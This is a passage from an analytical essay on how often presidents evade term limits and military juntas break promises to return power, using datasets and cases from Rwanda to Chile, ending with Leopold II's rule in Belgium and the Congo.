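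Deciding what counted as an attempt was harder. Formal steps, such as introducing an amendment or bringing a court case, always counted. For vaguer proposals, Versteeg and colleagues asked whether the president had done anything concrete, and whether the idea had led to major protests or a campaign of intimidation. They included Frederick Chiluba of Zambia, who pushed for an amendment while his supporters harassed its opponents, and gave up the day before the bill was due in parliament. They excluded Cristina Fernández de Kirchner of Argentina, who never acted on her supporters' suggestion of a third term. They also excluded Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, who admitted he had wanted to stay but did nothing because he knew he would fail.

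Rawlings's case shows why the number of attempts to stay in office underestimates the number of presidents who wanted to stay. A president who expects to lose a vote in parliament has good reason to retire without trying, and he is then counted with the presidents who were glad to leave.

Versteeg and colleagues found 60 attempts to evade term limits and classify 40 as successful. Leaders who had first come to power through democratic elections made 46 of the 60, so democratic elections fail to screen out many leaders who later try to stay. The figure also suggests that the African pattern, in which most evaders had come to power by force or with military support, does not hold worldwide. It does not show that elected leaders are especially likely to try, because most presidents with term limits probably came to power through democratic elections.

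### A quarter, a third or a half

Versteeg and colleagues report that at least a third of the presidents who reached the end of their terms tried to stay, although 60 attempts out of 234 is only 26%. The percentages differ because the 234 are dates on which terms were due to end, and some presidents died, resigned or lost power before then. For 60 attempts to be at least a third, no more than 180 presidents can have reached the end. Versteeg and colleagues don't give this number where they report the result, so it is only an inference from their percentages, but it is believable because leaving early is very common in the longer historical record.

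They also report that about half of the presidents who reached their term limits outside the world's strongest democracies tried to stay in office. Assuming that nearly all the attempts took place in these other countries, about 120 presidents reached their limits there and about 60 did so in the strongest democracies.

The figure of a third slightly overstates how often presidents try to keep power for themselves, because six of the 60 attempts were meant to benefit a past or future president. In Costa Rica, for example, the former president Óscar Arias and his supporters persuaded the supreme court to strike down the ban on re-election so that he could run again. Removing these six leaves 54 attempts, or 30% of 180.

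The denominator also needs a small correction to include presidents whose attempts to stay brought them down before their terms ended. Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso, for example, fell in October 2014, about a year before he was due to leave. If his attempt counts, he must also be counted among the presidents who could have made one. After both corrections, the best estimate is that somewhat more than a quarter of presidents at their limits tried to stay.

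### Five ways to stay

| Strategy | Attempts | Successes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 | Paul Kagame, Rwanda |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 | Omar al-Bashir, Sudan |
| Have judges reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 | Daniel Ortega, Nicaragua |
| Install a successor who will take orders | 6 | 2 | Vladimir Putin, Russia |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 | José Eduardo dos Santos, Angola |

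These numbers required some choices because Versteeg and colleagues contradict themselves in several places. Their table gives amendments a success rate of 60%, but their text counts 25 successes out of 40, which is 62.5%. The text must be right, since only 25 makes the successes add up to 40. The table lists six attempts to install an obedient successor and a later passage lists five, though both list two successes. The introduction puts the success rate for attempts to delay elections at about two-thirds, but the table lists all three attempts as successful. The table's percentages for how often presidents used each strategy also add up to 106. These errors are too small to change the general picture.

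A more serious problem is that the recorded successes include presidents who did not stay past their limits. In Senegal, Abdoulaye Wade persuaded the Constitutional Council in 2012 that his first term did not count because it had begun under an older constitution, but he then lost the election and conceded. Versteeg and colleagues acknowledge that he did not overstay, but still record this strategy as having worked every time. Evo Morales of Bolivia won a similar ruling, and then another that abolished the limit, but he resigned under pressure from protesters and the army in November 2019, before the extra term could begin. So fewer than 40 of these presidents stayed past their limits.

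Presidents who want to stay past their term limits most often amend the constitution, because that makes staying legal. Kagame did this the most smoothly. He had led Rwanda since his forces ended the genocide in 1994, and the constitution required him to leave in 2017. In 2015, about 3.6 million people, in a country with six million voters, signed petitions asking parliament to let him run again. Members of parliament claimed in a report that they had found only ten Rwandans who objected. Both chambers approved the amendment, and the official result of the referendum was over 98% in favour.

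Kagame took no public position until the amendment process was over. He then told Rwandans that they attached so much importance to his staying that he could only accept, but that he did not think the country needed "an eternal leader". The amendment let him run for one more seven-year term and then two five-year terms, so he could stay until 2034, when he will be 77. It limits later presidents to ten years.

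No one can tell how many of the signatures were sincere. Kagame had achieved stability and rapid economic growth in Rwanda. But his party had representatives watching over every ten households, and refusing to sign could have been dangerous. When the people who ask a ruler to stay are afraid of him, neither their request nor his reluctance is good evidence of what either side wants.

Versteeg and colleagues report that all 16 proposals to abolish presidential term limits succeeded, while 11 of the 15 proposals to add one term failed. They suggest this is because only very powerful presidents dare to propose abolition. That is probably right, but the perfect record is doubtful. By their own account, Bakili Muluzi of Malawi tried to abolish the limit in 2002 and fell three votes short, then asked for one extra term and failed again. They seem to have classified him only by his second proposal.

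Restarting the count requires a new constitution, and presidents can't always control its contents. Bashir seized power in Sudan in 1989 and got new constitutions in 1998 and 2005. Both limited presidents to two five-year terms, but his earlier years in power did not count towards the limit. Zimbabwe's new constitution was less favourable to Robert Mugabe, because it set a term limit for the first time and nearly included an age limit that would have removed him.

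Going to court is easier, since the president has to persuade only a few judges, and he may have chosen them. In 2009, Nicaragua's supreme court agreed with Ortega that the limit violated his right to equal treatment, because legislators had no such limit. It added that barring him from re-election would cause his "political death". Bolivia's constitution mentioned term limits in four articles, but in 2017 its highest constitutional court concluded that the drafters had not really wanted them and had accepted them only as a compromise. Both courts also relied on an international treaty protecting the right to take part in politics. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets that treaty, rejected their reading in 2021.

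Installing an obedient successor usually fails, either because the successor stops obeying or because he never gets into office. In Cameroon, Ahmadou Ahidjo chose Paul Biya, who stopped obeying him. In Kenya in 2002, Daniel arap Moi chose the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta because he thought Kenyatta could "be guided". Senior members of Moi's party, who had been waiting for their own turn, joined the opposition and helped defeat Kenyatta.

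By 2008, Vladimir Putin had served the two consecutive terms that Russia allowed, so he backed Dmitry Medvedev for president and became prime minister. Medvedev had never run for office before and owed his political career to Putin. Russia extended the presidential term from four years to six, and Putin returned to the presidency in 2012. In 2020 he obtained constitutional amendments that excluded his previous terms from the limit, which could keep him in office until 2036. A list of presidents who left office on time would include both Putin in 2008 and Nelson Mandela, although only Mandela gave up power.

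### Why attempts failed

Twenty of the 60 attempts failed. Fifteen of these were attempts to amend the constitution, and in 12 of those the president met more resistance than he expected. Versteeg and colleagues explain this with an idea from the political scientist Timur Kuran, who observed that people under an authoritarian government often hide their real opinions. The president hears mostly praise, and so do his opponents, who each think they are almost alone. A proposal to change the term limit gives them all something to oppose at the same time, and a small protest can grow quickly.

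In Paraguay, where presidents may serve only one term, Horacio Cartes appeared to have the votes in 2017 for a constitutional amendment allowing re-election. His party was strong in both chambers and had allies in the opposition who wanted their own former president back. After the Senate approved the amendment, protesters set fire to part of the Congress building, and one of them died. The Catholic Church also opposed the amendment, and Cartes announced in a letter to the Archbishop of Asunción that he would not run. Crowds also burned the parliament in Burkina Faso, where Compaoré had ruled for 27 years, and the army then made him resign.

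Four of the 12 presidents backed down quickly when they saw how unpopular their proposed amendments were. The other eight kept going, often by harassing and intimidating their opponents. Twelve cases are too few for a reliable percentage, but most presidents who had gone as far as proposing an amendment seem not to have taken public opposition as a reason to stop.

Other politicians blocked some presidents' attempts to stay past their term limits. Chiluba's party turned against him in Zambia, as Olusegun Obasanjo's did in Nigeria. Their colleagues had a reason to do this even if they did not care about democracy, because ambitious people in a ruling party can only become president if the current one leaves. The same incentive helps explain why Mexico's ruling party could replace its president every six years for so long.

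Legislative rules matter most when a president is close to having enough votes. Nearly every country requires more than a simple majority to amend its constitution. If Malawi had required only a simple majority, Muluzi would have abolished his limit on his first attempt. But a high threshold does little against a president who controls the legislature. Rwanda required a three-quarters vote in both chambers and a referendum to change the president's term, and Kagame easily won all of these votes.

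Presidents can also find ways around very strict rules. Rafael Correa of Ecuador did not have enough votes to amend the constitution, so he called a referendum on writing a new one. Under the Honduran constitution, anyone who proposed changing the one-term limit would be removed from office. In 2009 the army, with the support of Congress and the supreme court, exiled President Manuel Zelaya because they suspected he was planning to propose such a change. Less than six years later, the supreme court abolished the limit.

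Courts rarely stopped presidents from staying past their term limits. In the years that Versteeg and colleagues studied, only Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked a president, while courts helped in 30% of the successful attempts to stay. Niger's Constitutional Court tried to stop Mamadou Tandja in 2009 by ruling that his referendum on staying three more years was illegal. He dissolved parliament, replaced the judges, ruled by decree and held the referendum anyway. He then stayed on under a new constitution until soldiers overthrew him in February 2010. Tandja came very close to ignoring the old constitution outright, which Versteeg and colleagues say no president in their data did. It prohibited any change to the term limit, and he assumed emergency powers without the parliamentary approval it required.

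Álvaro Uribe of Colombia accepted a court ruling that kept him from seeking a third term. He had already changed the constitution once to win a second term, and by some reports nine in ten Colombians approved of him. Congress agreed to hold a referendum on a third term, but the Constitutional Court blocked it in February 2010. The court found procedural faults in the proposal by seven votes to two, and held by five to four that so large a change would replace the constitution, which only a specially elected assembly could do. Uribe could have called for such an assembly or attacked the court, but he left office that August.

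Uribe wanted to stay in office and used every ordinary legal method to do it, but he would not break the rules once he had lost. He therefore doesn't fit very well with either the rulers who left willingly or the ambitious ones. A president like that is fairly safe in a country with independent judges, but we don't know what Uribe would have done if the judges had owed him their jobs.

### The record since 1875

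Ginsburg and colleagues' longer record covers 644 heads of state with term limits since 1875. Of these, 292 left early and 352 reached their limits. Among the 352, 89 (25%) tried to stay and 71 succeeded, so 281 left when their time was up.

This 25% should be compared with the third that Versteeg and colleagues report, not their 26%, because both the 25% and the third exclude presidents who left early. The comparison suggests that presidents have become somewhat more likely to try to stay, but the true historical rate was probably above 25%, because many old failed attempts seem to have left little trace in the history books. Ginsburg and colleagues found only 18 failed attempts in about 130 years, while Versteeg and colleagues found 20 in less than two decades. More presidents have term limits now than in 1900, but probably not enough to explain this difference. Ginsburg and colleagues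 themselves warn that attempts that came to nothing are hard to find, and they count Zelaya as having left early.

The methods have changed more clearly. Of the 71 leaders who stayed, 29 amended the constitution and 27 replaced it. Another five suspended it or used a coup, and the remaining ten ignored it or left no clear record of what they did. Leaders who amended the constitution typically gained about four years, compared with six for those who replaced it and ten for those who suspended it.

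Of the 160 leaders who took office in a democracy, 15 (9%) stayed beyond their limits, compared with 56 of 192 (29%) elsewhere. These figures include only successful attempts, and Ginsburg and colleagues set a low bar for calling a country democratic. The 15 include Alexander Lukashenko, because Belarus was still a democracy by their measure when he took office in 1994. They also include Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil, who each got the constitution changed to allow a second term and then handed over to the opposition. A stricter definition of democracy would probably make the rate in democracies even lower.

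Presidents in democracies might leave on time because voters choose better people, or because the people they choose know they could not get away with staying. Ginsburg and colleagues say they cannot tell which. If voters choose better people, the low rate of overstaying is evidence that some people can be trusted with power and that elections help to find them. If the presidents left because they had no chance of staying, we can learn as little about their character from their departures as from those of the Roman dictators who had no army.

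Some national histories favour the second explanation. In Costa Rica, mass protests stopped President Bernardo Soto from staying in 1889, and only one later president overstayed, through an amendment. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in 1972, shortly before his second and last term was due to end, and ruled until a popular uprising removed him in 1986. Politicians there have since tried several times to extend a president's time in office, and failed each time. Filipino politicians probably didn't become much less ambitious after 1986, but they had seen what happened to Marcos. These are only two countries, though, and people who grow up in a stable democracy may also come to believe that presidents should leave.

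A president can leave office on time without giving up power. Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, announced in 1938 that he would follow the American two-term custom, and let his vice-president take over. After Franklin Roosevelt broke the custom, Trujillo returned to the presidency. He stepped down again in 1952, this time in favour of his brother.

### Current rulers

In July 2026, Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom around the world, published a more recent count. *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026) found at least 36 countries whose current head of state had changed the rules on term limits to stay in power, or had benefited from such a change. More than 85% of these leaders governed countries that Freedom House rates Not Free, and the rest governed countries rated Partly Free.

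A count of current rulers exaggerates how often presidents overstay, so it is not a base rate. Biya, who changed Cameroon's constitution in 2008, would appear in every such count since, while a president who left on time that year would appear in none. The link between overstaying and a lack of freedom is also partly circular, because a president who abolishes his own term limit makes his country less free.

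Even so, the practice is still common. In 2025, presidents in six countries (Cameroon, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti, El Salvador and Guinea-Bissau) extended their time in office or removed obstacles to doing so. In Djibouti, the obstacle was a maximum age for candidates. In Togo, a new constitution in 2024 moved executive power from the presidency to a different office, and President Faure Gnassingbé then took that office, which has no term limit and is not directly elected.

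Presidents who prolong their time in office are sometimes overthrown. Alpha Condé of Guinea used a new constitution to reset his term count and won a third term in 2020, but the army overthrew him the following year. In Guinea-Bissau, soldiers removed Umaro Sissoco Embaló in November 2025, after he had delayed an election by a year. Like Nkrumah in Ghana, both presidents had blocked the peaceful means of replacing them.

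### Museveni, Bukele and Sall

Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda in 1986 after a guerrilla war. He declared that Africa's problem was "leaders who want to overstay in power", not its people. Uganda had suffered badly under Idi Amin and Milton Obote. Museveni later said he had meant leaders who stay without winning elections.

Uganda's 1995 constitution limited presidents to two five-year terms. Museveni won elections in 1996 and 2001, and told voters in 2001 that the term would be his last. Parliament abolished the term limit in 2005. The constitution also barred anyone over 75 from running, which would have excluded Museveni from the next election, when he would be about 77. Parliament removed the age limit in 2017. In January 2026 he won a seventh term at 81, and security forces attacked people who protested the result.

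Museveni may have been sincere in 1986. He was in his early forties, had just won a war, and was condemning a temptation he would not face for years. By the time he faced it, he had been in power for almost two decades. He had loyal commanders and a great deal to lose, and he probably believed that Uganda needed him. Someone choosing a ruler by his stated principles could easily have chosen Museveni in 1986, or Bolívar in 1821.

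Nayib Bukele of El Salvador got past his term limit much faster, and with more obvious public support. He won a free election in 2019, when the constitution prohibited presidents from serving two terms in a row. In 2021 his party won control of the legislature and replaced the judges of the constitutional court, and the new judges ruled that he could run again. He won by an enormous margin in 2024, mainly because his government had crushed the country's violent gangs, using emergency powers to imprison tens of thousands of people, often with little evidence. In July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits and lengthened the term from five years to six.

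Unlike Kagame, Bukele probably would have won a completely fair vote on whether he could stay. But voters need to be able to change their minds, and Bukele first removed the judges who could have restrained him. If he becomes unpopular in 2035, Salvadorans may no longer be able to get rid of him. This is a problem even for those who would defend him because term limits prevent voters from choosing the president they want. Bukele went from his first election to unlimited terms in six years, so rulers do not always spend decades in office before they try to stay.

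Macky Sall became president of Senegal in 2012 by defeating Abdoulaye Wade, who was seeking a third term. Sall had promised to shorten the presidential term and enforce the two-term limit. A referendum in 2016 shortened the term, and some of Sall's supporters then argued that his first term no longer counted toward the limit, an argument very close to the one Wade had used. Sall refused for years to say whether he agreed, and he did not announce until July 2023, after deadly protests, that he would not run again.

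In February 2024, Sall postponed the election for his successor three weeks before it was due, citing a dispute over which candidates the Constitutional Council had approved. Police removed opposition members from parliament's chamber, and parliament then set a new date in December. The delay would have kept Sall in office for most of another year. Grothe and Vaughan count it as an attempt to evade the limit, and it meets the definition used here, although he sought extra months rather than another term. People protested, and the Constitutional Council, which had let Wade run in 2012, ruled the delay illegal. Sall accepted the ruling. His party's candidate lost to the opposition in March, and Sall left office on 2 April, the day his term ended.

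## Military rulers who promised to return power to civilians

An officer who overthrows a government has no set date for leaving, unlike a president with a term limit. Many coup leaders therefore announce a date themselves, often promising elections within a year or two. We can check whether they held the elections and whether they left.

### Elections after coups

In *Electoral Reversals*, Goemans and Marinov (2011) examined whether 210 successful coups between 1960 and 2004 led to competitive elections, in which the ruler's office was at stake and opposition parties could run. Within five years, 25% of the 167 coups up to 1990 had led to such an election, compared with 74% of the 43 later coups.

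They attribute the change mainly to foreign aid. During the Cold War, Western governments often tolerated dictators who sided with them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they had less reason to, and poor countries had lost the main alternative donor. From 1997 American law required the president to suspend aid to a country after a coup, and the European Union suspended aid to several countries in the 1990s. In Niger, aid funded about 80% of the government's operating budget. The officer who took power there in 1999 quickly assured the European Union that he would hold elections. That December he handed power to Mamadou Tandja, the president who refused to leave ten years later.

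Goemans and Marinov treat a coup leader's decision to leave as a calculation. Keeping power is worth 1 to him, and losing it by force is worth 0, so trying to stay is worth *β*, the probability that he would succeed. Calling an election is worth *t*, the value to him of the policies that a typical voter would choose. He tries to stay if *β* is at least *t*. For example, an officer who values those policies at 0.5 will try to stay if his chance of keeping power is 70%. If he loses the aid that pays his troops and his chance falls to 40%, he will call an election, even though his ambition hasn't changed.

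The data fit this theory fairly well. After 1990, but not before, countries that depended more on Western aid held elections sooner after a coup. But the kind of person who attempts a coup may also have changed. Goemans (2014), in *A coup for democracy?*, points out that plotters who expect to lose from an election have less reason to seize power if they will soon have to hold one. Some of the rise from 25% to 74% may therefore have come from ambitious officers deciding not to attempt coups.

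In The Conversation's *Military coups in Africa*, the political scientist Sebastian Elischer describes a later study, done with Justin Hoyle, of coups between 1989 and 2017. It looked closely at 12 transitions in Egypt, Mauritania, Niger, Fiji and Thailand. Unlike earlier work, it found that dependence on aid made no discernible difference to whether the soldiers withdrew, and neither did membership in an international organisation with rules against coups. The most important factor was whether the army as a whole had a reason to support the junta, the group of officers who had taken power. The junta usually had that support if the coup protected the country's territory, public order or the army's own privileges. If the coup served only a faction, staying in power risked splitting the army.

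Twelve transitions are too few to rule out a moderate effect of aid. The two studies also measure different things, since a junta can hold an election to satisfy donors and then make sure it wins. *How to sell a coup*, which covers military regimes from 1946 to 2014, supports a role for foreign pressure. It found that officers who had overthrown an elected government were less likely to hold elections, unless they were tied to American military aid.

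### Holding an election and leaving power

Goemans and Marinov found that the coup leader was out of power after the election in 78% of the Cold War cases and 76% of the later ones. If the same percentages apply to elections held within five years, about 20% of the Cold War coups and 56% of the later ones led to an election that left the coup leader out of power.

Even that probably overstates how many soldiers gave up power. After the Cold War, the incumbent lost only 51% of the elections. Some coup leaders must therefore have left office before the vote, and an ally may have replaced them. Elischer and Hoyle use a stricter test, counting a junta as withdrawing only if it neither takes part in the election nor interferes with it. Half of the juntas in their 32 cases withdrew by this test. Inclusive Peace's *Trajectories Following Military Coups d'Etat* (2025) reports that most coups end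 with the junta's withdrawal, but that depends on what counts as withdrawing.

Armies have several ways to hold an election without risking much. Elischer's *Military coups are key to understanding contemporary autocracies* lists 11 coups between 1992 and 2017 after which soldiers kept power while holding multiparty elections. Thailand's junta formed its own party before the 2019 election. After the vote, a military-appointed electoral commission changed the formula for distributing seats, which helped that party. Of the 11 armies, only Gambia's had lost its political influence when Elischer wrote. He chose these cases because the army had entrenched itself, so we can't use them to estimate how often armies do so.

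General Salou Djibo, whose soldiers overthrew Tandja in 2010, held elections and handed power to the winner the following year. But as Goemans notes, he first secured immunity for himself and the other plotters. Sulla also had immunity when he retired. An officer who expects to be prosecuted may reasonably think it too risky to keep his promise.

### Pinochet and the 1988 plebiscite

Augusto Pinochet, who took power in Chile in a 1973 coup, agreed to a vote on whether he would remain president. The 1980 constitution gave him eight more years in office, after which the commanders of the armed forces and police would name a single candidate for the next eight. They named Pinochet. Voters could accept or reject him, and a rejection would lead to an open election the following year.

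On 5 October 1988, about 56% of Chilean voters rejected another term for Augusto Pinochet. His government delayed announcing the results that night. Fernando Matthei, the air force commander, told reporters outside the presidential palace that the opposition had won. Matthei later said that Pinochet then asked the other commanders to sign a document giving him emergency powers, and that they refused. Pinochet left the presidency in March 1990 but remained commander of the army until 1998.

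Pinochet was one of the rulers who tried to stay and failed. He had accepted a date for leaving when he expected to win the vote, so Chileans could infer little from this about what he would do if he lost. The other commanders had supported a brutal dictatorship for years, and may have wanted mainly to protect a constitution that was very generous to the armed forces. Whatever their reasons, he could not easily overrule them, because they had independent authority over their own services and a share in making the country's laws.

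### The juntas of 2020 to 2026

Soldiers have taken power in about ten countries since 2020. The table covers six of them.

| Country and ruler | Early promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mali, Assimi Goïta | Elections in February 2022 | Received a five-year term without an election in 2025 |
| Myanmar, Min Aung Hlaing | Elections after a one-year emergency | Elections almost five years after the coup, which the army's party won |
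| Chad, Mahamat Déby | An 18-month transition | Ran for president in 2024 and won |
| Guinea, Mamady Doumbouya | No member of the junta would run | Ran for president in 2025 and won |
| Burkina Faso, Ibrahim Traoré | Elections by mid-2024 | Postponed them to 2029, then abandoned them |
| Guinea-Bissau, Horta Inta-a | Elections in December 2026 | Postponed them to November 2028 |

None of these juntas has handed power to an independent civilian government. In Guinea-Bissau the new date has not arrived, so it is too early to say what Inta-a will do.

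Goïta changed his promises most often. After his first coup in August 2020, he accepted a civilian-led interim government, but he removed its leaders the following May. Al Arabiya's *Mali military junta defies regional bloc, pushes for five-year transition* (2022) reports that his government then asked for a five-year transition. Under pressure from neighbouring countries, it settled on a handover in March 2024, but it abandoned that plan too. According to allAfrica's *Mali Junta Hints End to Military Rule*, the soldiers had also said at first that they would not seek office after the transition. In 2025 the unelected legislature made Goïta president for five years and allowed itself to renew the term as often as necessary.

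Doumbouya and Déby used elections to stay in power. In 2021 Guinea's junta adopted a charter that barred its members from running in the elections that would end the transition. A new constitution in 2025 omitted the ban, and Doumbouya won the presidency that December. In Chad, a national conference that much of the opposition boycotted extended the transition by two years and allowed Déby to run. A rule against running would be a fairly strong commitment if the junta could not change it, but both juntas controlled how the next rules were written.

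Myanmar's junta kept extending its state of emergency while it fought a civil war, and it dissolved the party that had won the previous election. Voting in December 2025 and January 2026 excluded large areas that the army did not control. The constitution reserves a quarter of the seats in the new parliament for soldiers, and the parliament chooses the president.

Traoré eventually stopped promising to leave. *Burkina Faso’s Cancelled Democracy* (Firmin, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Traoré told people to forget about democracy because it "isn’t for us". By then his government had banned all political parties and dissolved the electoral commission, according to Africanews' *Burkina Faso’s Traoré rejects democracy, extends military rule* (2026). In The World's *The future of Burkina Faso’s democracy is in question* (2026), the political scientist Leonardo Villalón says that military rulers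 used to have to talk about democracy to justify themselves. He thinks Traoré could stop doing so because he was strong at home and the United States had signalled that democracy was no longer its priority in the region.

This is what the aid theory predicts once Western governments stop insisting on elections, but it also fits Elischer and Hoyle's theory. In 2023 Elischer warned that the juntas in Mali, Burkina Faso and Chad could rely on the wider army, since they had acted in response to threats to the country's territory or the army's interests. He was right that a return to civilian rule was unlikely. But foreign pressure weakened in the same years, so we can't tell from these cases which explanation matters more.

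Guinea-Bissau's junta broke its promise on the first anniversary of its coup by postponing elections to 2028. It said the country lacked the technical, material and financial means for a credible vote, according to Africanews' *Guinea-Bissau's military government defends postponement of elections* (2026). That may be partly true, since the country is so poor, but the same government had held a national referendum in August that increased the president's powers. allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Junta Pushes Elections to 2028, Extending Rule By Two Years* reports that in October it barred the overthrown president, who wanted to run, from returning to the country.

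A military ruler can also hold elections within the promised time and stay in power by winning them. General Brice Oligui Nguema took power in Gabon in 2023 and promised a two-year transition. He held the presidential election in April 2025, a few months early, and won with about 95% of the vote.

### What a promise predicts

A junta's promise to leave power is useful evidence only if juntas that intend to stay are less likely to make it. Suppose half of all juntas will leave, all of them promise to, and 90% of the rest make the same promise. A promise would then raise the probability that a junta will leave from 50% to only about 53%.

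Rulers who intend to stay in power have a good reason to promise to leave. Yukawa, Fujita and colleagues (2023), in *Our rule is only temporary*, collected statements soldiers made after coups and found that promises of temporary rule reduced protests and hostile foreign reactions, though only after the Cold War. A promise therefore gives a junta time in its first months, when it is often weakest. By the promised date for handing over power, the junta may have replaced unreliable officers and arrested its main opponents.

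Five military rulers of Nigeria committed themselves to dates for returning power to civilians. General Yakubu Gowon promised civilian rule by 1976, but announced in 1974 that the date was unrealistic, and other officers overthrew him the next year. Olusegun Obasanjo kept to the 1979 date his predecessor had set. Ibrahim Babangida moved his handover from 1990 to 1992 and then to 1993, and cancelled the result of the 1993 presidential election. Sani Abacha promised to hand over in October 1998, but died that June, after all five legal parties had nominated him for president. His successor, Abdulsalami Abubakar, handed over in May 1999.

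Two of the five rulers, Obasanjo and Abubakar, handed over to elected civilians on time. Their promises sounded much like the others', and the length of the timetable would not have predicted who would hand over, because Obasanjo's transition took four years and Abubakar's less than one. The first postponement was a better predictor. Gowon and Babangida never handed over to an elected government after postponing, and so far none of the postponing juntas in the table has handed over to an independent one. The sample is small, but it suggests that a ruler who misses his own first deadline deserves much less trust than one who has just announced it.

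A junta's actions before the deadline can also help show whether it will keep its promise. A ruler who bans parties or dissolves the electoral commission makes his promise harder to keep, usually by choice. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) find that whether a coup leads to democracy depends largely on whether a popular movement accompanies it, since a strong movement can make the new rulers feel too vulnerable to refuse a transition.

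### Officers who faced the choice more than once

Obasanjo kept the promise to hand power to civilians in 1979. He had taken over in 1976, after soldiers murdered the ruler who had set the date for the handover, and could have used the murder as an excuse for delay. That he didn't is some reason to trust him with power again. But he also knew that officers had overthrown Gowon after Gowon broke a similar promise, so he may have been sincere, afraid of a coup, or both.

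Nigerians elected Obasanjo president in 1999 and again in 2003. In 2006 his allies tried to amend the constitution to allow a third term, and legislators said they had been offered money for their votes. Obasanjo has always denied wanting a third term, but he had many chances to stop the campaign. It counts as an attempt to evade the term limit whether or not he wanted the term. The Senate rejected the amendment in May 2006, and he left office a year later.

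Jerry Rawlings first took power in Ghana in June 1979, after soldiers freed him from prison during his trial for mutiny. The previous military government had already scheduled elections for that month. Rawlings let them go ahead and handed power to the winner, Hilla Limann, in September. Before the handover, his government executed eight senior officers, including three former heads of state. One of the three, Akwasi Afrifa, had helped overthrow Nkrumah and was executed even though he had handed power to civilians in 1969.

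At the end of 1981, Rawlings overthrew Limann. He ruled for 11 years without a national election, then won two as a civilian and left at his term limit in January 2001. He wanted to stay but expected to fail, so he did not give up power voluntarily. His departure in September 1979 was closer to voluntary, but he took power back after only 27 months, and his conduct that September proved a very poor guide to the next two decades.

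Amadou Toumani Touré was more consistent. In March 1991, after soldiers had fired on protesters in Mali, he arrested the country's dictator, Moussa Traoré. He shared the interim government with civilians, did not run in the election that followed, and handed over power to the winner in June 1992. Goemans and Marinov contrast this with the Greek colonels, who also seized power during a period of protests, in 1967, and stayed in power until a disastrous confrontation with Turkey in 1974.

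Touré left the army and won presidential elections in 2002 and 2007. In March 2012, about a month before the election to choose his successor, soldiers overthrew him. He had not tried to change the two-term limit and was not a candidate, so he would probably have left office again.

A past handover may still help predict whether a ruler will give up power again, despite these three cases. We can compare two decisions only for rulers who returned to power, and someone who wants to return is probably more likely than average to want to stay. Abubakar handed over power in 1999 and never held office again, so he had no second decision to compare. Leaving out rulers like him makes past restraint look less reliable than it is.

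Each man also made his two decisions in quite different circumstances. Rawlings had been in power for less than four months when he handed over in 1979, and for 19 years when he reached his term limit. Obasanjo had ruled for less than four years before his first handover, which the country's officers expected. By 2006 he was in his seventh year as an elected president, with a party that owed him a great deal and economic reforms that his supporters said only he could finish. A handover after a short time in power, with other officers watching, is therefore decent evidence of what the same person would do with another short mandate on similar terms, but much weaker evidence of what they would do after a decade in power or with nobody able to object.

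A ruler's early bad conduct can also mislead about how he will act later. Muhammadu Buhari took power in Nigeria in a coup at the end of 1983 and set no date for elections before other officers overthrew him in 1985. Thirty years later he won the presidency in an election. He served the two terms the constitution allowed, made no serious attempt at a third, and left office in 2023.

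## Leopold II as king of Belgium and owner of the Congo

More than two decades passed between Obasanjo's two decisions about leaving power, so either the man or his situation could have changed. Leopold II, by contrast, ruled two countries at the same time. He was king of the Belgians from 1865 until he died in 1909, under a constitution that let him do little without ministers and a parliament. From 1885 to 1908 he was also the sole owner of the Congo Free State, a territory more than seventy times the size of Belgium, where he needed nobody's permission. Belgium gained some of its first labour laws during his reign, while in the Congo his agents took hostages and killed people to collect rubber.

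### A king with ministers

Every official act of a Belgian king needed a minister's signature, and the ministers needed a majority in parliament. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) reports that Leopold twice got rid of cabinets whose policies he disliked, and that he openly regretted the constitution's limits on his power.

Bueno de Mesquita nevertheless considers Leopold an excellent king of Belgium. Workers gained the right to strike, and in 1886 he strongly supported a public works programme to reduce unemployment. In 1889 he backed a law that banned employing children under twelve and limited older children to twelve hours of work a day.

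Bueno de Mesquita probably gives Leopold too much credit for Belgium's reforms. He lists compulsory primary education among them, but Belgium did not introduce it until 1914, after Leopold's death. The labour laws followed riots and strikes in 1886, and parliament gave all men the vote in 1893 during a general strike. Leopold accepted these reforms and sometimes helped them along, but pressure from other people determined how quickly they came. His record in Belgium is therefore better evidence of how he behaved when he could not act alone than of whether he cared about Belgian workers.

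### The rubber regime

After years of looking for a colony, Leopold persuaded the major powers in 1884 and 1885 to recognise his private association's claim to the Congo basin, partly by promising to allow free trade and fight the slave trade. The Belgian parliament allowed him to become head of the new state in a personal capacity, and he ruled it without ever going there.

His government claimed for the state all land that Africans were not living on or farming, including the forests where wild rubber vines grew. Leopold kept some of the forest for himself and granted much of the rest to companies in which the state held shares. In the 1890s, demand for bicycle tyres and then car tyres made rubber very valuable.

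The state and the companies demanded a fixed weight of rubber from each village, and the agents who collected it earned commissions. The Force Publique, an army of African soldiers under European officers, enforced the quotas. Soldiers burned villages, shot people who resisted, and held women hostage until the men brought in enough rubber. Officers wanted proof that the soldiers had not wasted cartridges on hunting, so the soldiers brought back the right hands of the people they killed. Some cut hands off living people to make up the number.

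The quotas and commissions rewarded violence, and hardly any courts in the interior punished it, so atrocities could happen without a specific order from Leopold. He could have changed all of this by decree, and he knew about the complaints. In 1896, after missionaries' reports had reached the newspapers, he appointed a commission of missionaries to protect the Congolese, but none of its members worked in the main rubber districts and it rarely met.

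### The inquiries, the death toll and the end of his rule

In 1903 the British consul, Roger Casement, travelled up the river and interviewed witnesses. His report, Casement (1904), *Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma*, contains testimony about killings, mutilations and beatings. At Lukolela, which he had visited in 1887, he found that the population had fallen from about 5,000 to fewer than 600. People there blamed sleeping sickness and hunger as well as the officials' demands for labour.

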